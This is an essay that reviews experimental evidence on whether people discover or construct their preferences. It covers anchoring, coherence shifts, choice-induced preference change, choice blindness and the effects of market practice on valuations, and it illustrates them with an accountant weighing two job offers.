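Anchoring in general is one of the sturdier findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors and finds an average difference of 0.83 standard deviations, which stays large after correction for publication bias, but that figure covers judgments of every kind. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) found that anchors still affected people's beliefs 10 to 14 days later, though less strongly. An anchor that changes what someone believes a wine costs could change what she offers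 for it without changing how much she likes wine.

### A range of values or noise around one

Ariely and his coauthors suggested that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices rather than a single value. She might be sure she would buy an average wine at $5 and refuse it at $30, but unsure about the prices in between. If she agrees to buy it at $25, she will use that choice as a precedent and value a better wine at more than $25.

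The later experiments show that a die roll does not usually decide where in such a range an ordinary buyer or seller ends up, but the range may still exist. The corrected evidence fits a seller who finds any price from €4 to €9 acceptable for a bottle of wine and picks €6 because she remembers paying that for another bottle. It also fits a seller who values the wine at €6 and reports that value with some random error.

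To test whether people have a single value with random errors or a range of acceptable prices, researchers could ask the same people to price a short, a medium and a long sound in several sessions, far enough apart for them to forget their earlier answers. Each session would start with either the shortest or the longest sound, chosen at random. If a person values the medium sound at $5 and makes random errors, her average price for it should approach $5 whichever sound comes first. If any price from $3 to $7 is acceptable to her, she might average $6 when she starts with the short sound and $4 when she starts with the long one, and more sessions would not close the gap. The 2003 data look more like a range, since people asked for $5.56 for the medium sound in one order and $3.65 in the other, but each person took part only once.

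A known value with a consistent bias could produce the same gap. The researchers should therefore also ask, in a separate session, for the highest payment each person would certainly turn down and the lowest she would certainly accept. If she has a range, the order should move her price between those limits but seldom past them, and the prices of people with wider limits should move further. If she has a known value, the limits should be close together, and a strong enough bias would push her price outside them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found from more than 50,000 anchored estimates that existing measures of how easily an individual is anchored are unreliable, so this test would need many answers from each person or a comparison of large groups.

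## Experiments on how reasoning and choosing change preferences

The anchors in those experiments came from outside the person, such as from a die, a computer or a social security card. People's own deliberation could also change their valuations. If the accountant begins to lean towards the county, she may come to dread the firm's 45-minute commute more than she did before, and the extra $8,000 may start to seem less useful. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. As someone makes a decision, their ratings of the options' features change to fit the option they come to favour. Experiments on coherence shifts come closest to observing coherentification as it happens.

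### Rating a commute before and after choosing a job

Simon and colleagues looked for these shifts in students' choice between two department-store jobs. Before learning anything about the offers, the 80 students rated how desirable they would find various job features, such as an 18-minute commute or a cubicle, and how much weight they would give to commuting, office space, vacation and salary. After an unrelated task, they read the offers. The job at Splendor came with a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below the industry average of $40,000. The job at Bonnie's Best offered more vacation and paid $800 above the average, but came with a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. The students chose a job and then rated the same features again.

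The researchers also added location, a feature the students had not rated. Half the students read that Splendor was in a lively part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull industrial area, and the other half read the reverse. When Splendor had the good location, 92% of students chose it, and when Bonnie's Best had it, 72% chose Bonnie's Best. Students who chose Splendor rated its office and commute more favourably than before and the other job's salary and vacation less favourably, and students who chose Bonnie's Best did the opposite. The weights students gave these features shifted in the same way, except for salary. Good restaurants near an office are not evidence about how unpleasant a 40-minute drive is, so these shifts are hard to explain as reasonable inferences from new information.

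People might only talk up a job once they have committed themselves to it. To check this, Simon and colleagues ran a second experiment with 80 more students, without the difference in location. They told the students that a corporation might buy one of the chains and cancel its new jobs, so they should hold off deciding. The students rated the features while they waited, and only afterwards said which job they were leaning towards. The table gives the average desirability scores on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores favour Splendor:

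| Final choice | Before the offers | While waiting | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Splendor | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Among students who chose Bonnie's Best, most of the shift came before they committed to a choice. Students who chose Splendor shifted so little that chance could explain it, so the evidence that these shifts come before commitment comes from only one of the two groups. Simon and Holyoak had found larger shifts in earlier experiments with legal cases, perhaps because people can reinterpret an ambiguous argument more easily than they can persuade themselves that a lower salary is better.

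### How a network settles

Simon and colleagues explain coherence shifts with a model called constraint satisfaction. Edge's *Constraint Satisfaction* defines a constraint as a condition that someone must take into account when solving a problem or making a decision. It gives the example of a couple arranging a bedroom with an old headboard so rickety that it had to lean against a wall. The accountant's reasons are looser constraints because she can override any of them, but she still has to find a decision that fits them reasonably well.

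A small network for her decision has four nodes: the county job, the firm's job, the importance of a short commute and the importance of pay. Each node has an activation, a number for how strongly she currently favours that job or cares about that feature. Supporting links join nodes that go together, and inhibiting links join nodes that conflict. Caring about the commute supports the county job and inhibits the firm's, while caring about pay does the reverse. The links work in both directions, so leaning towards the county job also makes the commute seem more important.

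Suppose the commute starts at 6 out of 10, pay starts at 5, both jobs start at 0, and every link has a strength of 0.4.

1. Each job gets 0.4 times the feature that supports it, minus 0.4 times the feature that inhibits it. The county gets (0.4 × 6) − (0.4 × 5) = 0.4, and the firm gets −0.4.
2. Each feature gets its starting value, plus 0.4 times the job it supports, minus 0.4 times the job it inhibits. The commute gets 6 + (0.4 × 0.4) − (0.4 × −0.4) = 6.32, and pay gets 4.68.
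3. The network repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing, which is called settling.

| Round | County | Firm | Commute | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 6.32 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 0.66 | −0.66 | 6.52 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 6.66 | 4.34 |
| Settled | 1.11 | −1.11 | 6.89 | 4.11 |

The gap between the two features grows from 1 point to nearly 2.8, although the accountant has learned nothing new about driving or money. Here the weights and the choice affect each other, whereas in the weighted-sum model the weights determine the choice and are not affected by it.

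The same network can reproduce the effect of location. If the firm's lively location adds 1 to its activation in every round, the network settles at 0.78 for the firm and 0.22 for the county. The value for the commute falls from 6 to 5.78 and the value for pay rises from 5 to 5.22, even though neither has anything to do with restaurants.

The model is consistent with a latent preference. Without the extra push, the accountant's starting values determine the result, and the network only enlarges a small lead the county already had. One could fairly say she preferred the county from the start and deliberated until she felt sure. This is less plausible if the two features start almost equal, because whatever she happens to think of first could then determine which job she chooses.

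### How long the shifts last

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job choice with 28 students and asked them to rate the features again a week later. The students were now told that both chains had moved out of state, so they no longer had to choose between them. The desirability ratings had shifted towards the chosen job at the time of the decision, but a week later they did not differ significantly from the original ratings. In a second experiment, 82 students chose between two pairs of jobs and gave their last ratings within about 15 minutes. By then the shifts had disappeared in three of the four groups of choosers, but they persisted among those who had chosen the better-paid job at Bonnie's Best.

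The network could explain this, because its activations are temporary while its links and starting values last longer. When the accountant stops thinking about the two jobs, they no longer influence the features, and her ratings drift back to 6 and 5.

The recovery was incomplete, however. Students had lowered the importance of the features on which their chosen job did badly from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and a week later the ratings had risen only to 4.8. The wording of the questions may also have affected the ratings. At the point of decision, the questions named the employer, so a student might have rated the cubicle at Bonnie's Best as less bad because the job paid well. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could account for shifts in all the features, but the final questionnaire went back to the original wording, so this explanation would explain both the shift and its disappearance.

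If the shifts are temporary, they do not look much like discoveries. A student who had found out by careful thought that she disliked commuting more than she had realised should still dislike it as much a week later. The timing of a question would also matter. If the accountant is about to sign with the county when her friend asks for an equalizing salary, she may demand much more from the firm than she would have a few days earlier. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may overpay for things, or buy expensive warranties, because they decide when the chosen option looks most attractive. They may regret the decision once that option has lost its temporary advantage.

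### Choosing something and then liking it more

Jack Brehm began a related line of research in 1956. He asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives. The usual explanation was Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they rejected and the bad points of what they chose, so they adjust their opinions of both.

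In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are an imperfect measure of what people like, and a choice provides further evidence about it. Suppose that a student's true values for two posters are 8 and 6, and that each rating is too high or too low by 1 point, at random. She happens to rate both posters 7, so the experimenter asks her to choose between them, and she picks the one she truly likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 8 and 6:

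| | First rating | Average second rating | True value throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen poster | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Rejected poster | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The gap has grown from 0 to 2, as dissonance theory predicts, but her preferences have stayed the same. If true values of 6 and 8 are equally common, only half of the pairs that people rate 7 and 7 differ in true value. The other half show no spreading on average, so the average across all these pairs is 1 point.

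The same reasoning applies to repeated choices. Egan, Santos and Bloom offered four-year-olds a choice between two stickers that the children had rated equally, and then a choice between the rejected sticker and a third one with the same rating. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The researchers compared this with 50%, so it seemed to show that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less. But if a child chooses sticker A over sticker B, three rankings of A, B and the third sticker, C, are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of these, so a child with fixed preferences should pick B about a third of the time.

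Chen and Risen tested their argument by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students chose between the two rankings, as in the usual design, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose only after the second ranking. The prints they later chose and rejected had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, which their choices could not have caused. In a second study, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for students who chose before the second ranking and by 0.94 for those who chose after it. This suggests that choosing has some effect, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

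Chen and Risen also gave a general proof that the classic design produces spreading when preferences are fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong as stated, because spreading can also be zero or negative. For example, a student whose true values for two posters are 8 and 6 might first rate them 9 and 5. If she chooses the better one and her second ratings average 8 and 6, the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. The result holds when the first ratings are equal, as in the table. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the classic design is flawed but think decades of positive results are still informative.

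Later researchers have found several ways around the problem. One is to subtract the spreading that appears when people choose only after rating the options twice. Another is to have people choose without knowing which option they are picking. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed only nonsense strings, so the picks could not reveal their preferences. People still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen.

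Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four studies with corrected designs and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the classic design. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40, with no evidence that publication bias explained it. The larger analysis is better evidence, and the two estimates are compatible. Choosing seems very likely to change people's ratings, though by less than psychologists used to think.

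It is less clear whether choosing changes later choices between things people can actually win. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had some participants choose each of eight lotteries over a plainly worse one, while others rejected the same lotteries for plainly better ones. Everyone then chose between each of the eight lotteries and a new one. Among the 586 people who had always taken the better lottery at first, those who had previously chosen the eight lotteries picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. This counts against the idea that people come to like whatever they have chosen. But one lottery was plainly better in each of the first choices, so people had no reason to change how they weighed chances against prizes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hard decisions such as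 the accountant's.

In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had people rate snacks before, during and after choosing between 50 pairs. One group rated both snacks on a 100-point scale while deciding, then clicked on the one they preferred. By the time they clicked, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected snacks had widened by 4.0 points. In the final ratings, it was 2.1 points wider than at the start. Another group's ratings served as the choice, and the corresponding figures were 6.5 and 2.2 points. The first group's figures are more reliable, because in the second group a slip of the slider could determine which snack counted as chosen. Lee and Holyoak concluded from simulations that the statistical artefact could not explain their results.

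These results suggest a mixture of temporary and lasting change. The part of the gap that faded looks like the inflation in the job experiments. The part that remained could be a correction to a hasty first rating, as when someone remembers while deciding that a certain brand of crisps is too salty. In about a fifth of the difficult choices, people picked the snack they had first rated lower and then rated it higher at the end. But the remaining change could also be a new preference that had not yet faded, since the last ratings came soon after the choices.

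The artefact is less of a problem for the job experiments because Simon and colleagues gave everyone the same offers rather than picking options with matching ratings. Passing moods could still distort the results. A student who wanted comfort that afternoon might choose the private office and also rate offices highly, and the mood would be gone a week later. Moods are a less plausible explanation in the first experiment, where the researchers assigned the good location at random and the location strongly influenced which job students chose.

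### Listing reasons

Deliberation may help people reach a decision without improving it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues tested this by asking students to evaluate five posters and choose one to take home. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two were paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises. The others were a cartoon of animals in a balloon and two photographs of cats with funny captions. Half the students first explained why they liked or disliked each poster. The other half explained why they had chosen their degree subject.

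Students who had not analysed the posters rated the paintings about 7 out of 9 and the humorous posters about 4, and 95% of them took a painting home. The Dish's *How Do We Know What We Want?* (2013) reports that 64% of the students who had given reasons took a painting home. About three weeks later, these students were less satisfied with their choice than those who had not analysed the posters.

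Wilson and colleagues think that people looking for reasons concentrate on features that are easy to put into words. It's easier to say what is funny about a photograph of a cat than what is good about the irises. On this account, the students already liked the paintings, but their reasons gave them an inaccurate idea of what they liked. This explanation fits the latent view quite well, but the results also fit the view that the students constructed a preference from the reasons they could think of, and that this preference faded once the poster was on the wall. Both accounts allow the order in which people think of reasons to matter, as it does in query theory.

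The satisfaction result may have a simpler explanation. More of the students who gave reasons took home a humorous poster, and they might have tired of the joke even if the poster was what they wanted on the day. Ruling this out would require comparing students who took the same poster with and without giving reasons.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found a similar effect with strawberry jam. Among 49 students, those who analysed why they liked or disliked each brand agreed less with experts' ratings than those who did not. Another study compared the preferences of 243 students choosing college courses with expert opinion. Disagreeing with experts is weak evidence of error in matters of taste, because people can reasonably like different jams. Expert advice is more relevant to courses, because a course can be badly taught even if its description appeals to a student.

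The poster study seems to lack close replications. In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and Zeger van Olden ran a related experiment in which people chose posters either immediately, after careful thought, or after a distracting task. Those who had been distracted were the most satisfied weeks later. However, the experiment was part of a research programme on the benefits of unconscious thought, and a 2015 meta-analysis and large replication attempt by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no reliable support for the programme's central claim.

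The poster study is therefore weak grounds for telling the accountant to trust her gut. She has facts to compare, such as pensions and the length of the contract, that she could not take in at a glance. The study does suggest that explaining herself to her friend may lead her to give too little weight to her colleagues, because she cannot say exactly what bothered her about them. Pay and driving time are easier to state than the dullness of the county office. This is also a problem for Moran's picture of someone who settles what to want by considering reasons, because the reasons that are easiest to give may not be the ones that person will care about later.

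### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment on whether people would notice if they were given the option they had rejected. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and slid across the copy of the rejected face. A black tabletop helped hide the card left behind.

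Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Participants objected on the spot to only about 13% of the swaps. They detected no more than 26%, even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Lumen Learning's *Pitfalls to Problem Solving* says that people justified a choice they had not made more than 75% of the time. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

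Politeness probably does not explain most of this. The experimenters asked participants who had noticed nothing whether they would notice such a swap in a future experiment, and 84% said they would. People who had spotted the trick and kept quiet would have had little reason to give that answer.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, with jars that had a lid at each end and a different jam in each half. After a shopper chose a jam, the experimenters turned the jar over and offered a second taste from the other half. The study also tested teas, and shoppers detected no more than a third of all the swaps. In 2012, the researchers used a questionnaire with a hidden flap to reverse moral statements that people had just rated. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals. Many then argued for the opposite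 of the view they had marked.

Believing that one has made a choice can affect later choices. In another experiment with faces, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people the same pairs again after the swaps. People were more likely to choose a face that they had first rejected but received as their own choice. The experimenters decided which pairs to swap, so the experiment avoids the main flaw in Brehm's design. Selection can still bias the results if researchers analyse only the swaps that people didn't notice. People probably miss more swaps when they had only a slight preference, and slight preferences are more likely to change anyway.

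In 2018, Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues tested how long such changes last. They secretly reversed some of people's answers about political issues. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. A week later, both groups' opinions were still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

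### Whether there are hidden preferences

The psychologist Nick Chater, who worked on the experiment with repeated choices between faces, draws on such results in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) to argue that people have no store of hidden beliefs and preferences to consult. They improvise each answer as they need it, and they seem consistent because they remember earlier answers and treat them as precedents. He reasons that if people explained their choices by consulting a stored preference, they should find it difficult to explain why they chose a face they had actually rejected. Instead they do it fluently, and Johansson and Hall found little difference between explanations of real and false choices.

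That is good evidence that people often make up their explanations, but weaker evidence that they make up their preferences. Someone can find one face more attractive without knowing why, and may invent a reason when an experimenter asks. Chater's view also requires the attraction itself to be improvised. The results on later choices and political opinions bear more directly on this claim, because the choices and opinions changed too, not just the explanations.

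Another reply is that the preferences in these experiments were mostly weak. Choosing between two strangers' faces had no consequences, and most people had no prior opinion about either face. In the supermarket, shoppers noticed more swaps when the two flavours were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, but they still missed about half. A person who has wanted for years to work near her children's school would presumably notice if someone handed her a contract for a job across town.

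People also have good reason to trust the experimenter. Suppose a participant is 90% sure that she pointed to the face on the left, and thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 that an experimenter would secretly swap the photographs. She then turns over the photograph she was given and sees the face that was on the right. Either she is wrong about where she pointed, which had a probability of 0.1, or she is right and the experimenter tricked her, which had a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The chance that she made a mistake is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 99%. She can reasonably conclude that she chose the face in her hand and must have liked it.

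This reply can explain why someone would choose the same face again. A person who knows her latent preference poorly may take her apparent choice as evidence of it and be misled. But trust in the false evidence does not easily explain why political views shifted more among people who gave arguments than among those who did not, because both groups had received the same false evidence about their earlier answers. Thinking of arguments for a position seems to have moved people towards it. A defender of latent preferences could say that the arguments brought to mind considerations people already cared about, though the same people might have found just as many on the other side.

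Chater's view also has difficulty with the job experiments. Before the students had seen either offer, their ratings of separate features already leaned slightly towards the job they would later choose. Chater can reply that those first ratings were also improvised and then served as precedents. But the students' second set of ratings was more recent, and they had just used it to make a decision, so it should have been at least as strong a precedent. A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to roughly where they started. This is slight evidence, because there were only 28 students and the wording of the questions changed, but it suggests that the students had some lasting attitudes to commuting and cubicles that their decision did not replace.

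## Experiments with practice, feedback and the chance to revise

Nearly everyone in the experiments with faces, posters and job offers was making an unfamiliar choice for the first time, and few found out whether they had chosen badly. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis, which attributes much of the inconsistency in experiments to this lack of practice.

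Plott described three stages. People who are new to a task choose impulsively and somewhat at random, though they are already trying to get what they want. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become steadier and more consistent. Eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally, which matters more in markets and committees than in private decisions. Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Plott thought people end up with "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences. On this view, the accountant gave her friend a beginner's answer, and by her sixth job she should know what she wants from a job.

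The hypothesis is easy to defend against contrary evidence. If people still contradict themselves after five rounds of practice, a defender can say that they needed ten. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, noted that the hypothesis seems to shield expected utility theory, the standard account of choice between gambles, from experiments that contradict it. To be testable, it has to predict the effects of practice. Contradictions should become rarer, not just more evenly split between directions. People who start from different irrelevant numbers should also come to give the same answers on average, because those numbers have nothing to do with the preferences they are discovering.

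In a comment on Plott's paper that same year, Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott treated rational choice as if it needed no explanation and used psychology only to explain errors. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and such cues also help explain how they judge distances accurately.

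The same could be true of prices. People who start from the prize and take a little off will set a sensible price for a safe bet and too high a price for a long shot, so a sensible price isn't evidence that the answer reflects a stored preference. Kahneman's argument allows for stored preferences, but it implies that consistent answers need an explanation too.

### What practice removes

The quickest way to eliminate preference reversals is to make people lose money by them. Take again the player who chooses the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 15. An experimenter can use her as a money pump by selling her the long shot for 15, letting her swap it for the safer bet, and buying that back for 8. She ends up with no bet and 7 fewer chips. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through losing cycles of this kind. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between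 Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that the participants quickly became consistent and remained so with new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that this learning carried over even to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

Any consistent ranking would have stopped the losses, so these people had a reason to become consistent whether or not they had a preference to discover. How they became consistent is more informative. A player can escape the cycle by lowering her price for the long shot or by choosing the long shot, and in the 2003 study people mainly lowered the price. This suggests that their choices were firmer than their prices, and it fits the earlier finding that most reversals come from overpricing long shots. But it is weak evidence about everyday markets, where, as Loomes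 and colleagues point out, hardly anyone except a confidence trickster exploits a person's inconsistencies so openly.

Ordinary trading has weaker effects. In 1996, James Cox and David Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions without any such penalty. The usual reversals came to outnumber the opposite kind by a smaller margin, and the total number of reversals fell by less.

John List studied people who already had experience before the experiment, at a market for sports cards. In a study published in 2003, he gave each person one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference to how much people wanted it, about half should have swapped. About 45% of dealers did, compared with about 23% of other visitors. People who find it easy to part with things may be more likely to become dealers, but List later encouraged a random selection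 of people to trade more, and their experience had a similar effect. Dealers are not always consistent, however. In 2002, List found that they bid less for a set of cards when it came with some inferior extra cards.

For some inconsistencies, feedback seems to matter more than repetition. In one version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the same as the first with each chance of winning divided by four. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, expected utility theory therefore rules out this combination:

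If u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000), then 0.25 × u($3,000) > 0.2 × u($4,000)

Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker tested how practice affects such choices in 2006. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) reports that repetition made violations rarer only when it came with feedback. Perhaps people who watched gambles pay off or fail learned how much they minded losing. But they may also have begun to think of the gambles as a long series in which only the average matters. That would make them more consistent without teaching them how much they would value $3,000.

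### When one price pulls the next

Practice in a market also exposes people to prices, which may influence their valuations. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) called this the shaping hypothesis in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*. Under this hypothesis, someone with vague preferences moves her valuation towards the last price she saw, even if that price gives her no information about what the item is worth to her.

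Shaping, in which people move their bids and asking prices toward the market price, can look like learning. Several experimenters have found that the endowment effect, the gap between people's selling and buying prices, shrinks in repeated auctions. Many of them used second-price auctions, in which the seller with the lowest asking price receives the second-lowest asking price, and the buyer with the highest bid pays the second-highest bid. Suppose five people ask $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 for a mug, and bid $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 for one. The price is $5 in both auctions, which is below the middle asking price of $6 and above the middle bid of $4. If everyone then moves their asking price and bid halfway to $5, the middle asking price falls to $5.50 and the middle bid rises to $4.50. This halves the gap from $2 to $1 without anyone discovering how much they value the mug.

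In 2001, Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler compared two kinds of auction for mugs, with ten people in each. In second-price auctions, bids rose over the rounds and asking prices fell. In ninth-price auctions, which produce low prices for buyers and high prices for sellers, bids fell and asking prices rose. This is hard to explain as people discovering how much they valued the mug, because the auction rules had no bearing on how much anyone liked it.

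In their later experiment, Loomes and colleagues removed this slant by setting the price at the middle bid or asking price. They put 175 students into 33 groups to buy and sell two bets, with six rounds of each auction. The long shot had a 19% chance of paying £18, and the safer bet had an 81% chance of paying £4. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
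| Average gap between selling and buying values, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average gap, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Usual reversals, using selling values | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversals, using selling values | 10 | 19 |
| Usual reversals, using buying values | 39 | 41 |
| Opposite reversals, using buying values | 10 | 12 |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and by the last round the market prices no longer differed significantly. But reversals did not become rarer, going from 59 to 61 with selling values and from 49 to 53 with buying values. The number of groups whose market price was higher for the long shot, even though most members chose the safer bet, fell from ten to three in the selling auctions and rose from five to eight in the buying auctions. These numbers are too small to test.

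Loomes and colleagues suggest that the gap comes partly from bargaining habits, such as asking for more than one would accept, which people drop once they understand the auction. Starting from the prize when pricing a bet is a different sort of habit, because the auction tells a student only the price and whether she has traded, which would not show her that she thinks about long shots in a peculiar way. The students had six rounds to practise their prices but chose between the bets only once, which is a weakness of the experiment. The researchers doubt that more practice at choosing would have helped, because people tend to become more cautious over a long series of choices, and choosing the safer bet more often would add to the usual reversals.

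Braga, Humphrey and Starmer also reported mixed results in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies – and creates new ones* (2009). According to Tufano (2008), their work found no significant evidence that earlier prices pull bids towards them. Tufano looked for this effect in a different way in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*

Tufano used a mixture of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a glucose drink, because nobody would know a market price for it. Two hundred students tasted it and then stated, in each of six rounds, how much money they would need to drink 60 ml. They were randomly divided into 32 groups, and the median demand in each group set the price. Anyone who had demanded less than the price drank the mixture on the spot.

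If the students were discovering how much they disliked the drink, the average demand should have stayed similar across groups. In the first round, differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in demands, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%, because demands had become more alike within each group and more different between groups. Tufano also tried to influence the first demands by showing students different anchors, from 5p to £1.25, but these had no significant effect. Prices based on other people's answers seem to have influenced students more than arbitrary numbers did.

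### Prices without costly mistakes

A market can correct a mistake only if the mistake costs something. If a seller values a lottery at £4 but asks for £6, she misses a good sale when the price is £5 and has a reason to ask for less next time. When the price is £8, she sells anyway and gets no sign that she asked for too much. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, call the correction of costly mistakes market discipline. They ran an experiment with 204 students in markets with almost no market discipline.

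Some students in these markets owned a poor lottery, with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9. Others owned a good one, which paid £7 or £14, and one person in each group owned a lottery that paid £7 or £9. Nobody could ask for less than their lottery's lower prize or more than its higher prize, so the middle asking price always fell between £7 and £9. That was a high price for the poor lottery, and 93% of its owners sold in at least six of the first seven rounds. They had hardly any costly mistakes to correct, yet their median asking price rose from £4.40 to £6.45 over eight rounds. In control groups, where everyone owned the poor lottery, the median fell from £4.00 to £3.70.

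Isoni and colleagues then put the owners of the poor lottery into groups of their own, where asking for too much could cost them a sale. The owners lowered their asking prices on joining the new groups, before seeing any prices there. The average market price was £5.53 in the first round and £4.42 in the eighth, compared with £3.68 in the eighth round of the control groups. The eighth-round difference was only just significant in a one-tailed test. The evidence that market prices influence people's valuations is therefore stronger than the evidence that this influence persists when asking too much can cost them a sale.

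Another part of the study suggests that it does survive. Everyone owned a lottery with a 5% chance of £50 and a 95% chance of £1. Before trading, they guessed the price in another group by picking a range from a list. One list began at "£20 or more", and the other at £1 to £2. Groups that saw the high list set an average first price of £10.19, and the others set £6.90. After eight rounds the prices were £6.33 and £4.38, and the difference was still significant.

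If people had no underlying preferences, it is hard to see why the owners of the poor lottery would have lowered their asking prices before they saw a new price. If they had precise preferences, and eight rounds were enough to discover them, the groups should have ended with the same prices. Isoni and colleagues suggest that each person knows only that her value lies within some interval. Someone who is sure that a lottery is worth between £3.50 and £4.50 to her will regret selling it for £3, but she could settle on £3.70 or £4.40 and see no mistake to correct. This resembles the range of acceptable prices that Ariely and his coauthors proposed after their anchoring experiments.

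Someone who believes in precise preferences could argue that a seller may know exactly what the lottery is worth to her but hate selling it for less than she expected to get, which would give her a real reason to ask for more after seeing high prices. This could also explain why high prices raised valuations more than low prices lowered them. But on this account, what she wants depends partly on the price she expects, so trading cannot reveal a value that is independent of the market.

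### Showing people their own contradictions

Researchers can also point out a contradiction and let people decide what to do about it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. The rules included transitivity and independence, which the Allais choices break. All six standard rules were adopted by 60% of participants, while 64.5% adopted none of the six control rules, which stated the opposite. Most people were therefore not just agreeing with whatever they read.

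The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had adopted. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck made the stronger claims that a majority did so and that most violations were mistakes.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, then showed them their inconsistent choices and let them reconsider. On average, the students' revised answers fitted every axiom better except one, which concerned comparisons with what might have happened instead.

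Slovic and Tversky had found more resistance in 1974, when most people who made the Allais choices stood by them even after reading an argument for the rule they had broken. The results may differ because Slovic and Tversky also presented an argument against the rule, while Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to adopt rules before any conflict arose. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the recent methods as involving some "education" or "preaching". A student who has just endorsed a rule and then sees that she has broken it may change her answer mainly to avoid looking foolish.

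Even sincere revisions show only that people want their choices to be consistent. They could want this without having a consistent ranking of the gambles. Someone who takes the certain $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 can obey the rule either by changing her second answer, which makes her cautious both times, or by changing her first, which makes her bold both times. The rule does not determine which answer she should change, just as transitivity would not determine how the accountant should repair her cycle among three jobs.

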